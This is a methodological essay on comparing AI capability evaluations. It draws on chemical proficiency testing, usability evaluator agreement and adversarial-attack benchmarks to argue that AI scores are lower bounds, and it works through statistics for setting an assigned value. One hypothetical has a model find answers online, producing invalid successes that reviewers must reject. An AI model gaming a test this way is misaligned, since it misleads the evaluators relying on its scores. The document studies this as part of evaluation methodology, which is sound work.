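The choice can make a considerable difference. In *GeoPT56*, Webb, Potts and colleagues (2025) used the mode for all three elements in this table. The figures are in milligrams per kilogram.

| Element | Robust average | Median | Mode | Longer tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
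| Zirconium | 483.1 | 489.2 | 503 | Low |
| Hafnium | 11.75 | 12.5 | 12.95 | Low |
| Cobalt | 3.908 | 3.24 | 3.063 | High |

Hafnium also occurs in zircon, so incomplete dissolution lowers both of the first two results. Under GeoPT's stricter research standard, the standard deviation for assessment of hafnium was 0.70. A laboratory that dissolved its sample completely and reported 13.4 would score +0.6 against the mode. It would score +2.3, outside the acceptable range, against the robust average, because low results from so many other laboratories had lowered that average.

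The organisers can't simply prefer higher results, because a method can also report too much, as happened with cobalt. Laboratories that used acid agreed well on cobalt, but many that pressed the powder into a pellet and measured it with X-rays reported too much. The amount of cobalt was too small for that method to measure precisely. Acid was therefore a good choice for cobalt, although it could fail for zirconium in the same rock.

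The highest result for zirconium, 1,785 mg/kg, would also have been a very poor assigned value. It was more than three times the mode and received a z score of +40.63. The assigned value of 503 mg/kg matches results from X-ray measurements of powder that laboratories had first melted into glass discs. Webb and colleagues call it a compromise because most results from several other methods were relatively high. They gave it provisional status because its uncertainty was 0.68 times the standard deviation for assessment, above the usual limit of 0.5.

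Zircon does not account for all of the low results. Pressed pellets, which are made without acid, also gave low results for zirconium, and the organisers do not know why. They could separate the pellet results from the acid results because every laboratory had to state its measuring technique and how it prepared the sample.

Geochemists know how to get the zirconium out. Potts, Webb and Thompson (2015), in *Bias in the determination of Zr, Y and rare earth element concentrations*, investigated low results for a river sediment in an earlier round. They compared the acid method with three others, including one that melts or sinters the sample before dissolving it and one that uses X-rays. The acid method worked if the laboratory heated the sample to 180 °C for 48 hours with at least 2 millilitres of hydrofluoric acid per 100 milligrams, but many laboratories had used milder conditions.

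Although the remedy is known, *Highlights from 25 Years of the GeoPT Programme* (Meisel, Webb and Rachetti, 2022) describes dissolving zircon as a recurring difficulty. GeoPT still scores deviations in both directions, so a laboratory with undissolved zircon gets a negative score, which gives it a reason to change its method.

The organisers can also test their own choices. They have sometimes distributed materials with a certified composition, and they report excellent agreement between the certified values and their own. When they sent out one material again after 18 years without identifying it, the new values were statistically identical to the old ones.

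### Usability problems that evaluators miss

Usability evaluators look for features of a product that confuse or delay its users, either by watching people use it or by inspecting it themselves. An evaluator's list of these problems is usually incomplete, because evaluators can miss some.

In *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998) had four evaluators separately analyse the same four videotaped sessions. Together, their lists contained 93 different problems. Only 20% of these appeared on all four lists, and 46% appeared on just one. Agreement was better for severe problems, but only 41% of those appeared on all four lists.

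By these figures, the average evaluator found only about half of the 93 problems, even though all four watched the same recordings. On average, each evaluator also found about 11 problems that the other three had missed. A fifth evaluator would probably have found more, so the combined list was probably incomplete.

Hertzum and Jacobsen (2003), in *The evaluator effect*, reviewed 11 studies and found the same pattern among novice and experienced evaluators, and in simple and complex products. Their measure, any-two agreement, is the number of problems both evaluators in a pair found divided by the number at least one of them found, averaged over all pairs. According to MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations*, agreement ranged from 5% to 65% across the methods they reviewed.

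Suppose one evaluator finds 12 problems and another finds 8, with 5 in common. Together they found 15, so any-two agreement is 5 / 15, or 33%. If all 8 of the second evaluator's problems had been among the first one's 12, agreement would have been 8 / 12, or 67%. The two lists don't contradict each other in either case, and two evaluators could have zero agreement without either making a false claim.

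According to MeasuringU's *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research*, Hertzum and Jacobsen considered kappa, a common measure of agreement that allows for chance, but found it unsuitable. Kappa normally requires a count of the items that both raters left out, and nobody can count the problems that both evaluators missed.

Pooling the lists gives a more complete result, but it also collects every false alarm. A longer list may come from a better evaluator, or from one who reports things that would never bother a user. Evaluators can also split one problem into several, or describe the same problem so differently that it looks like two. MeasuringU's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing* found that only one of the studies it checked had defined its method for deciding whether two descriptions matched. The lowest average any-two agreement in that review was 4%, but some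 of the measured disagreement may come from the matching.

Usability specialists have no equivalent of the geochemists' complete method, and they can't solve the problem by finding one excellent evaluator either. MeasuringU notes that a good evaluator will not necessarily find many problems in every product.

### Image classifiers under attack

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures. Attackers can make many classifiers mislabel a picture by changing its pixels slightly, often too little for a person to notice. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may change each one within a fixed limit.

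A weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is. Finding a harmful change to an image proves that the classifier is vulnerable on that image, but if one attack finds no such change, another still might. Every measured figure is therefore an upper bound on robustness, and a lower figure from a stronger attack is more accurate. By the same reasoning, AI capability scores are lower bounds.

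*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) addressed this with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. An image counts as correctly classified only if the classifier withstands all four. Croce and Hein found that some of the attacks failed badly on certain classifiers, but at least one always worked well.

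Two attacks can also succeed equally often but on different images. Suppose two attacks each defeat a classifier on 50 out of 100 images, and both succeed on 30 of the same images. Either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%. Together they defeat the classifier on 70 images, so its robust accuracy is at most 30%. Two testers who each used a different one of these attacks would have agreed on 50%, which is at least 20 points too high.

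False extremes are easier to rule out here than in usability testing. A successful attack has to produce an altered image, and anyone can check that the image stays within the limit and that the classifier gets it wrong.

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard that listed two figures for each of more than 120 defended classifiers. One was accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard test that made comparisons consistent. The other was the best known accuracy, which could reflect stronger attacks that researchers found later.

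The classifiers from that period are now mainly of historical interest, but the logic of the tests still applies. A system that withstands every known attack may not withstand the next one. For some classifiers, researchers can prove that no permitted change to an image changes the label the classifier gives it, which also gives a lower bound on robustness. Such proofs are usually much harder for large systems, so testers still rely heavily on attacks. People who test the safeguards of language models face the same difficulty with prompts that might get past those safeguards.

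### Which rules suit AI evaluations

The spirometry rule of rejecting invalid attempts and then reporting the largest remaining value suits AI capability scores well. Clinics decide in advance what makes a blow unacceptable, and most of their criteria are about how the patient performed it rather than whether the result seems plausible. AI evaluators can likewise decide before a test which actions will invalidate a success. Their task is harder because a model may find a shortcut that nobody has thought of, whereas spirometry software can measure a slow start on every blow.

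GeoPT's organisers could link low zirconium results to particular ways of preparing the sample only because laboratories had to describe their methods. The same requirement would suit AI evaluations, since an organiser comparing evaluators would need to know each one's scaffold, token budget, tools and number of attempts. If an evaluator that allowed 1 million tokens reported a low score, the token budget would be a likely explanation, as mild acid is for a low zirconium result.

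AI evaluators could also follow RobustBench and publish both a fixed-protocol score and the highest valid result so far for each model, along with the budget used to reach that result.

Combining successes from different procedures is more complicated. Suppose A and B test a model on the same 100 tasks, with a limit of 1 million tokens per task. The model solves 40 tasks with A's procedure and 35 with B's, including 25 that it solves with both, so it solves 50 in total. This does not show that the model can solve 50% of the tasks within 1 million tokens each, because running both procedures can use 2 million. Even with the higher limit, somebody has to recognise which attempt worked. AutoAttack avoids this difficulty because a successful attack is easy to recognise, and Croce and Hein kept its total computation similar to that of earlier evaluations.

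The spirometry test for agreement is much less useful to AI evaluators. Two similar large blows suggest that a patient has reached a physical limit, because the patient repeats one defined action and weak efforts tend to vary. An AI evaluator can run the same poor scaffold five times and get scores between 31% and 33% from a model that could reach 60% with a better one. The close agreement shows only that the evaluator has precisely measured the model's performance with the poor scaffold. Agreement at one token budget also can't reveal the extra tasks that a model would solve with a larger one, as models did in the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests.

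Agreement between very different procedures is better evidence. METR's own scaffolds and two commercial coding products gave similar time horizons, which makes it less likely that a fault in any one of them was holding the models back, though they could all have lacked something that a better procedure would provide. A spirometry operator has a clearer sign that a blow is complete, because the flow of air almost stops, whereas an AI model's score may level off because the procedure has reached its limit before the model has.

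The geochemists' use of the mode depends even more on outside knowledge. It works for zirconium because several methods that do not rely on mild acid can show roughly where the complete result lies. Suppose ten AI evaluators report valid scores for the same model within the same budget. Seven get about 36%, two get 50% and one gets 58%. The mode would be about 36%, although the other three results show that the model can do much better. If most evaluators share the same weakness, the mode will understate what the model can do.

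In this respect, AI evaluation is more like usability testing and attacks on image classifiers. In usability testing, nobody knows how many problems remain, and attackers usually do not know how much damage the best possible attack would do. One warning sign is that many tasks have been solved by only one of several evaluators. Some tasks that none of them solved are then probably within the model's reach, just as a fifth usability evaluator would probably have added to the list of 93 problems. The absence of such a pattern is weaker evidence that little was missed, since evaluators who use similar scaffolds tend to miss the same things.

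## How to measure agreement between lower bounds

Suppose five evaluators, A to E, test the same model on the same 200 tasks, with the same budget and the same rules about permitted procedures. The model solves 30% of the tasks in A's test, 32% in B's, 34% in C's, 35% in D's and 56% in E's. E has built its own scaffold, while the other four use similar public ones. Assume for now that every success is valid.

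E would be the outlier by the usual measures of agreement, although E's score may be the only one close to what the model can do.

### What a z score makes of the five results

An organiser without an independent reference value could use the median, 34%, as the assigned value. If there is no agreed tolerance, the organiser might estimate the standard deviation from the results. The five scores lie 4, 2, 0, 1 and 22 points from the median, and the median of these distances is 2. Multiplying this distance by 1.483, which makes it comparable to an ordinary standard deviation if errors follow a normal distribution, gives 3.0 points.

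| Evaluator | Tasks solved | Score | z score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30% | −1.3 |
| B | 64 | 32% | −0.7 |
| C | 68 | 34% | 0 |
| D | 70 | 35% | +0.3 |
| E | 112 | 56% | +7.4 |

The organiser would tell E to find its error and tell the other four they had done well. That would be bad advice for all five if the four lower scores share a weakness in elicitation. Robust statistics don't help, because chemists use them to stop one extreme result from moving the assigned value. With the ordinary mean of 37.4% and standard deviation of 10.6 points, E would score +1.8 and pass, but only because its own result raised the mean and widened the spread.

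*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public tool that already uses a simpler two-sided rule. The tool collects about 100,000 AI evaluation results and flags cases where organisations' scores for the same model and measure differ by more than 5% of the scale. It flagged 94 of the 181 groups of results that came from more than one organisation. It also lists the settings that differ, which helps readers look for a cause. But the flag is the same whether one evaluator scored too high or the other elicited too little, and the limit doesn't adjust for sample size. In the example, the tool would flag E against each of the other four.

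### When two claims conflict

Whether two scores conflict depends on what the evaluators claim. If B claims that the model can solve at least 32% of the tasks and E claims at least 56%, both are right if its capability is 60%. A claim that the model can solve at most 40% is different, because it cannot be true if E's is. A set of claims is compatible if

highest lower bound ≤ lowest upper bound.

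Lower bounds therefore never conflict with one another, however far apart they are.

The evaluators also have to allow for noise. The standard error of E's score is √(0.56 × 0.44 / 200), or 3.5 points. Its one-sided 95% lower limit is therefore 56 − 1.645 × 3.5, or about 50%. The same calculation gives about 27% for B. A claim of "at most 40%" still conflicts with E's result, but "at most 53%" would not clearly conflict with it. E's score is the highest of five, and the highest score tends to be inflated by luck, so a cautious reader could ask for a 99% limit, which is about 48%.

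This formula treats the 200 tasks as a random sample from a larger set. If the evaluators make claims only about these 200 tasks, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty, and the 50% limit is conservative if the attempts are independent.

A's ordinary two-sided 95% interval runs from about 24% to 36%, far below E's score, but the two results don't conflict. The upper end of the interval limits only what A's own procedure would score on similar tasks. To claim that the model can do no better, A would need a separate argument that no other permitted procedure would score higher.

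However, compatibility is a weak test, because an evaluator that tried one bad prompt and claimed "at least 0%" would never contradict another evaluator's lower bound. A useful measure also has to show how far one result is below another.

### How far one evaluator falls short of another

For two evaluators i and j with valid scores under the same budget and rules, the shortfall of i relative to j is

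shortfall(i, j) = max(0, score j − score i).

A, B, C and D fall short of E by 26, 24, 22 and 21 points, respectively. E's shortfall relative to A is zero.

Apart from noise, E's valid score cannot exceed the model's capability, so A's score must be at least 26 points below capability and may be further below. If capability is 70%, A falls short by 40 points and E by 14. The zero for E means only that A's total is no evidence of weak elicitation by E.

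### Comparing the results task by task

Totals hide which tasks the model solved. Here are the results for A and E:

| | Solved in E's test | Not solved in E's test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in A's test | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Not solved in A's test | 58 | 82 | 140 |
| Total | 112 | 88 | 200 |

E also obtained 54 of A's 60 successes (90%), but A obtained only 54 of E's 112 (48%). These percentages measure containment, the share of one evaluator's successes that the other also obtained. When one is high and the other low, the smaller set of successes is largely nested inside the larger.

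Containment needs a baseline, because an evaluator that solves most tasks will share many of any other evaluator's successes by chance. If A's successes were independent of E's, about 56% of them would also be among E's, compared with the actual figure of 90%.

Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement that usability researchers found unsuitable for their lists of problems, hides the nesting. A and E have the same result on 136 tasks, or 68%. With their overall success rates, they would agree on 47.6% by chance, so

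kappa = (0.68 − 0.476) / (1 − 0.476) = 0.39.

Two other evaluators might each solve 86 of the 200 tasks, with 56 in common. Their kappa would also be 0.39, but containment would be 65% in both directions, so neither set would be nested in the other. For A and E, kappa would have been only 0.50 even if all 60 of A's successes had been among E's.

Kappa also counts the 82 shared failures as agreement, even though both evaluators may have elicited too little on some of those tasks. Adding 200 tasks that the model fails in both tests would raise kappa from 0.39 to 0.54 but leave both containment figures unchanged.

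Because both evaluators used the same tasks, the table also allows a better estimate of noise. The 26-point difference has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the one-sided 95% lower limit on A's shortfall relative to E is about 20 points.

### The six tasks that only A solved

E has the higher score, but the model solved six tasks in A's test that it did not solve in E's. If those successes are valid, the model can do those tasks and E's test failed to show it. E's scaffold might, for example, mishandle a file format that A's handles correctly. Together the evaluators have shown that the model can solve 118 tasks, or 59%, at least for a user who can run both procedures and recognise which answer is right.

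Luck could also explain the six. If the model has an even chance of solving a task under each procedure, A will succeed and E will fail a quarter of the time. Twenty-four such tasks would produce six of these cases on average.

Models often solve a task in some attempts but not others. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), government institutes gave two open models ten attempts at each of the 79 capture-the-flag tasks in the InterCode benchmark. One model had mixed results on 57% of the tasks, and the other on 49%. Even an evaluator repeating its own test would therefore find some new successes and fail to reproduce some old ones.

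E can distinguish between the two explanations by running the six tasks ten more times with its own procedure. If the model solves them about half the time, E was probably unlucky. If it never solves them, A's procedure probably has something that E's lacks, and E should find out what it is.

A clearly better evaluator may still miss some tasks that a weaker one gets the model to solve. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, separating the effects of models, scaffolds and tasks. It estimates an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. A scaffold can therefore change which tasks a model solves without raising its total. Two evaluators that both report 35% may have found quite different abilities, and each would then have evidence that the other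 missed some of what the model can do.

Comparing individual answers can also show that a score of zero didn't measure the model's ability. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) compares official benchmark records with local reruns. On one reasoning benchmark, the official records for the Pythia models contained empty answers scored as zero, while the reruns contained real answers with low but non-zero scores. On a benchmark of factual questions, about 92% of individual scores matched, a rate consistent with random variation in the models' output.

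### Who has to prove what

E can give A the records of the 58 tasks that only E solved, and A can check them by replaying the solutions. A does not need E's scaffold or budget to do this, and often does not need the model.

A cannot offer anything comparable for its 140 failures. Rerunning A's procedure will probably produce the same failures, but this wouldn't show that the model cannot do the tasks, because that claim covers every permitted procedure, including those nobody has thought of.

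The burden of proof therefore falls first on E, because without records readers can't rule out that an unusually high score came from leaked answers or a lenient grader. E also has to show its failed runs, because replaying a solution does not reveal how many attempts it took or whether E stayed within the budget.

Once others have checked E's successes, anyone who still claims that capability is at most 40% has to say which of them are invalid. Repeating a low-scoring test does not refute those successes. About 20 of E's 112 successes would have to be invalid before its 95% lower limit dropped to 40%.

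A does not have to check all 112 successes. If it examines 30 chosen at random and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that no more than about one in ten of E's successes is invalid. That leaves about 101 valid successes and a lower limit of about 45%, which still conflicts with "at most 40%". This assumes that A would recognise an invalid success, but replaying a copied solution may not reveal that it was copied.

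Such checks depend on good records. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) advises evaluators to keep full logs of inputs, outputs and interactions with the test environment, along with the model version, provider, code version and settings. These logs may be unsuitable for publication, since they can contain a working cyberattack or the answer to a private test question. E could instead let another evaluator inspect them in confidence.

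Records of failed attempts are also useful, mainly because they help show which failures to discount. In the joint exercise, a keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One task's instructions referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and Seah and colleagues found that this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, the models could not download a file that a person could open in an ordinary browser, and both failed all ten times.

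### Three government institutes test one model

In the autumn of 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, in a pilot for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), since renamed NAAIMES. The pilot produced both an error and a difference in elicitation.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore first reported 89.9%, against 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. They then shared their code and output logs and traced the differences to token limits and to how their software extracted answers from the model's text. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

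The lowest score was the faulty one, and correcting the fault raised it by 6.3 points. This fits the argument that low scores often reflect a fault in the test, but it is a single case, and a bug in extracting answers can also mark wrong answers as right. Checking the logs showed which score was wrong, whereas averaging the original scores would have kept the error.

The second difference was deliberate. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the institutes used different prompts to see how much the choice mattered:

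| Institute | Prompt | Score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Basic instructions, no examples | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four examples | 77.5 |
| US | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples | 82.7 |

The F1 score combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes. The US institute spent extra time improving its prompt and scored highest.

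The method that flagged E passes all three institutes, although the UK's result is 9.4 points below the US's. The median is 77.5, the scaled median absolute deviation is 6.2, and the z scores are −0.7, 0 and +0.8. With only three results, a wide spread makes the differences between them look acceptable.

The 9.4 points may overstate the difference in what the institutes elicited from the model. F1 rewards answers that closely match the expected wording, so detailed instructions could raise the score by making answers shorter, even if the model understands the text no better. If the score is meant to reflect reading ability, someone would have to read the answers to find out how much of the gain comes from better understanding.

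### Fixing the scaffold and the budget

The five evaluators could avoid one-sided disagreement by agreeing on a single scaffold, token limit, set of prompts and grader. They would then all measure the same fixed-protocol score, and a result could be too high or too low. If E still reported 56% while the others found about 33%, E might have allowed too many tokens or used a faulty grader, and a z score would be a sensible way to flag E's result.

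The tolerance should be based on how much scores vary between repeated runs. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 complete runs of one configuration on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, a test of how well models use tools. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the variation is roughly normal, two evaluators who followed this protocol perfectly would differ by more than 15 points about 1 time in 20. Some of the variation came from the grader, an AI model that wrote new marking criteria for every run, so using the same criteria for every run should make the scores more stable.

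On very small tests, noise can be about half as large as the effect of a scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested models on 15 customer-service tasks. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by 27 points. Rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 with unchanged settings moved its score by 13 points, or two tasks.

Matching a protocol also takes more than copying a list of settings. *SafetyRepro* (2026) reports that one model's scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, differed by up to 21.7 points across three widely used software packages with the same nominal settings. The scores differed because the packages did not score the same thing. One, for instance, compared the probabilities the model assigned to a fixed list of answers. Evaluators who want a matched comparison should therefore share the code and first run it on a few of the same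 tasks.

Readers of published results can rarely check whether protocols match. In the collection that Reuel and colleagues examined, 95.6% of entries did not state the maximum number of tokens. For agent benchmarks, no entry stated the limits on the evaluation. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so those pairs had no second result to compare.

### Comparing curves instead of single scores

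Evaluators with different token budgets can still compare results if they record how many tokens the model had used when it solved each task. They can then use a single set of long runs to estimate the success rate at any smaller limit, by counting only the successes reached within that limit. Seah and colleagues used this method to estimate success rates at limits from 10,000 to 5 million tokens.

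Suppose A stopped at 2 million tokens per task and E stopped at 50 million. If E's records show that the model had solved 66 tasks by 2 million tokens, the scores at that limit are 30% for A and 33% for E, and the 3-point gap could be noise. Most of the original 26-point gap would then come from E's larger budget. If the model had already solved 105 tasks by that point in E's run, the scaffold would be the more likely explanation.

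The curve is only an approximation below E's limit, because a model told it has 2 million tokens may work differently from one told it has 50 million. The curve provides no direct evidence above that limit.

If two evaluators use the same scaffold, their curves should match at every budget, apart from noise, and a curve that is too high is as suspect as one that is too low. If they use different scaffolds, the curves may cross. A might do better up to 1 million tokens because its scaffold wastes fewer tokens on planning, while E does better beyond that. Each then has a shortfall relative to the other at some budgets, which a comparison of final scores would miss. At any given budget, the higher curve gives the better lower bound on capability.

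McFadyen and colleagues judge whether a score is still rising at the token limit by comparing it with the score at half the limit. They convert the difference into a slope, in points per tenfold increase in tokens, and call growth weak if the slope is below 1 point. If E's score rose from 53% at 25 million tokens to 56% at 50 million, the slope would be about 10 points, a clear sign that the score had not levelled off. On the UK AI Security Institute's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models still had slopes above 1 point at 50 million tokens.

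A flat curve is harder to interpret. In the joint exercise, one of the open models ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts on the Cybench benchmark, but raising the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens barely changed its score. The model tended to repeat plans that had already failed. Seah and colleagues concluded that lack of tokens was not the cause of the failures, although a scaffold that interrupted the repetition might still have raised its score.

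### Agreement at a deliberately low limit

Evaluators sometimes have good reason to keep a limit they know is too low. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute allows only 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates time horizons in cybersecurity. Without this cap, the best models solve so many tasks that the institute cannot calculate a time horizon. Keeping the cap and a simple scaffold also makes results comparable over time. In February 2026, the institute estimated on this basis that time horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024.

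The institute says that the cap causes its results to understate what the models can do, and it includes the cap in its claims. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. Another evaluator could reproduce that figure or find it too high or too low, but a much longer time horizon at 50 million tokens would not contradict it.

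Suppose that all five evaluators adopt such a cap and the same simple scaffold, and report 30, 30, 31, 31 and 32%. They agree closely, and each figure may be an accurate score for that fixed protocol. But if E's earlier result of 56% is valid at a larger budget, all five figures underestimate capability at that budget by at least 24 points. Agreement shows that evaluators can repeat a measurement, but not that the measurement is close to the quantity they want to know, because they can all be wrong by the same amount.

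A token limit lowers some models' scores more than others'. The two open models in the joint exercise gained almost nothing beyond 1 million tokens, so a limit of 2.5 million hardly affected them. GPT-5.5 solved five of the institute's six longest tasks on every attempt under that limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt once the institute removed the limit. Evaluators that all kept the limit could agree that GPT-5.5 can't reliably solve the sixth task, even though it can with more tokens.

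Adding tasks does not solve this problem. Hardy and colleagues estimated how reliably benchmarks rank models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models, because a different scaffold could change the order. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised reliability for the underlying models by at most about 0.10. In the five-evaluator example, a test with 20,000 tasks would give a very precise estimate of the score with the simple scaffold, but the 24-point gap would remain.

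A long list of participants doesn't guarantee many independent measurements. Nine institutes and government offices took part in the joint exercise, but only the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the models in its cybersecurity part. They used a common baseline and the same version of Cybench, so a fault in either could have affected all three. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) reviewed all three of the network's published joint exercises and found no record that Canada or Kenya had run a model in any of them, although both had contributed to the translation and analysis. To judge how much agreement between participants counts as evidence, a reader needs to know which of them ran the model and how much of the test they shared.

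## How to set the value evaluators are compared with

An organiser who compares AI evaluators needs an assigned value to compare their results with, just as the organiser of a chemical proficiency test does. The five evaluators who tested one model on the same 200 tasks reported 30, 32, 34, 35 and 56%. Reasonable rules for choosing the assigned value put it anywhere from 34% to about 60%. The choice of rule therefore determines whether the large errors are attributed to E, who reported 56%, or to the other four.

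| Rule | Assigned value | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 34% | Most evaluators elicit well |
| Highest score | 56% | All successes are valid and luck is small |
| Highest score after review, with an allowance for luck | At least about 40% | Reviewers catch the invalid successes |
| All tasks that anyone validly solved | 52.5% | Users can make many attempts and recognise a right answer |
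| Stochastic frontier model | 37.4% | Most evaluators fall only slightly short |
| Extrapolated curve | About 58–62% at four times the budget | Growth continues in a predictable way |
| Reference model | None for this model | Evaluators do equally well on both models |

### The median

With five evaluators, two can be wrong by any amount and the median will still lie within the range of the other three. The median is therefore a good choice when errors are rare or fall on both sides of the true value, as they should when everyone follows one fixed protocol.

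But the median does not correct for a weakness that most evaluators share. If the model's capability is 60%, the median is 26 points too low. More participants may not help. If twenty more evaluators used the same public scaffold as A, B, C and D, the median would be about 33% and would look more certain than before. AI evaluators also usually lack the independent methods that geochemists use to correct for such a weakness.

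Scoring against the median also discourages better elicitation. If a better scaffold raised D's score from 35% to 50%, the median would stay at 34%, and D's deviation from it would grow from 1 point to 16. An evaluator would get a better z score by copying the popular scaffold.

### The highest score

If valid scores can exceed capability only by luck, the highest one should be the closest to it. This rule gives 56%.

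Epoch AI uses a version of the rule in its Capabilities Index, which combines results from 59 benchmarks into one figure per model. When a model has several scores on a benchmark, such as from different reasoning settings or hosting providers, the index uses the highest to capture the upper end of what the model can do. Epoch AI groups scores only for models with the same name and release date, so a later version can't raise an earlier one's figure.

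The highest of several scores tends to be too high even if every success is valid. Suppose that five evaluators are equally good and that their scores differ from the true success rate only by independent random errors, which are equally likely to be positive or negative. The highest score is then too high unless all five errors are negative, which happens 1 time in 32.

The average excess follows from the distribution of the largest error. If Φ(x) is the probability that one error is below x standard deviations, the probability that all five are below x is Φ(x)⁵. With φ(x) as the height of the bell curve at x, the average of the largest error is

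∫ x · 5φ(x)Φ(x)⁴ dx = 1.163 standard deviations.

Multiplying by 3.5 gives 4.1 points. The same calculation gives 2.0 points for two evaluators, 5.4 for ten and 6.5 for twenty.

This bias is largest when the evaluators are equally good. If E's procedure is really 20 points better than the others, E will almost always have the highest score, and luck will lower it as often as raise it. The bias can also distort comparisons between models. If one model has results at six equally good settings and each result has independent noise of 2 points, its highest score will be about 2.5 points too high on average, while a model with only one result will have no such bias.

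Luck can't plausibly explain E's 21-point lead over D, but invalid successes can. Under this rule, one evaluator with a faulty grader or a leaked answer key would set the value every evaluator is compared with, and its own deviation from that value would be zero.

### The highest score after review

Now suppose that reviewers read E's records and reject 16 of its 112 successes because the model found the answers online. They find nothing wrong with the other evaluators' successes. E is left with 96 valid successes, or 48%. This is still the highest of the five scores, so it may be partly due to luck.

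Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen (2009), in *Intersection Bounds*, give an econometric method for this problem. They consider a quantity that must lie above each of several lower bounds and below each of several upper bounds. The best lower bound is the highest one, but researchers have only estimates of the bounds, and the highest estimate tends to be too high. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024), which applies the method, adds that the standard error of the highest estimate ignores the uncertainty in the others, any of which might have been the highest.

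The remedy is to make an allowance for error in every estimate before choosing the highest:

assigned value = the maximum of (score − k × standard error) over all evaluators.

The organiser chooses k so that there is a 95% chance that none of the scores is too high by more than k standard errors. For a single evaluator, k is 1.645. For five evaluators with independent errors, each error must stay below k standard errors with probability 0.95^(1/5), or 98.98%, which makes k about 2.32.

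| Evaluator | Valid score | Standard error (points) | Score after the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 3.2 | 22% |
| B | 32% | 3.3 | 24% |
| C | 34% | 3.3 | 26% |
| D | 35% | 3.4 | 27% |
| E | 48% | 3.5 | 40% |

The assigned value is therefore "at least about 40%". With 95% confidence, the best of the five procedures would solve at least that share of similar tasks, and the model's capability is at least what its best procedure achieves.

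Making the allowance first also stops a small, imprecise test from setting the value. If a sixth evaluator tried only 20 of the tasks and solved 12, its score of 60% would be the highest. But its standard error would be 11 points, so its score would be about 34% after the allowance, and E would still set the value.

An organiser who wants a best estimate rather than a cautious limit can use a smaller k. In general, no estimate of such a bound can be unbiased, so Chernozhukov and colleagues choose a k that puts the estimated lower bound at or below the true one at least half the time. For five independent errors, k is then 1.13 and the value is 44%. They also describe a way to leave out candidates that are clearly too low to matter. If the data justified leaving out A, B, C and D, the 95% limit would rise from 40% to 42%.

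These figures assume that the five errors are independent, but they are correlated because the evaluators used the same tasks. If the 200 tasks happen to be easier than most of their kind, all five scores will be too high. Because the evaluators share some of their luck, one is less likely to be much luckier than the rest. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the average excess of the highest score falls from 4.1 points to 2.9, and k falls from 2.32 to 2.23.

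The assigned value changes little here. It stays at about 40% with a correlation of 0.5 and could not exceed 42% even if the errors were identical. To find k for real data, the organiser can simulate many sets of five errors with the correlations seen in the task-by-task results, record the largest standardised error in each set and take the 95th percentile of those largest errors. Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend simulation because it generally gives tighter limits.

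The allowance accounts for luck but not for mistakes in the review. If the reviewers missed another 16 invalid successes, E's valid score would be 40% and the assigned value should have been about 32%. The method also doesn't correct for shortfall. E's scaffold may be far from the best possible, so the value needs the words "at least".

### Pooling the solved tasks

The organiser can also count every task that the model validly solved in any evaluator's test, including successes that the highest score does not include. Suppose the other evaluators add nine tasks to E's 96, six of them from A. The total is then 105 of 200, or 52.5%.

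Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) pools results in this way, though across models as well as procedures. It combines 127 runs on FrontierMath's three lower tiers. The best single run solved 29% of the 290 problems, while 165 (57%) were solved in at least one run.

Epoch AI sorted the runs into six groups, mostly by model. Of the 165 problems, 140 were solved by at least two groups. The 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other group had solved, while the 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, the only system with a web search tool, solved 14. Another evaluator with a different tool may therefore add more to the pool than many repeats of the same procedure.

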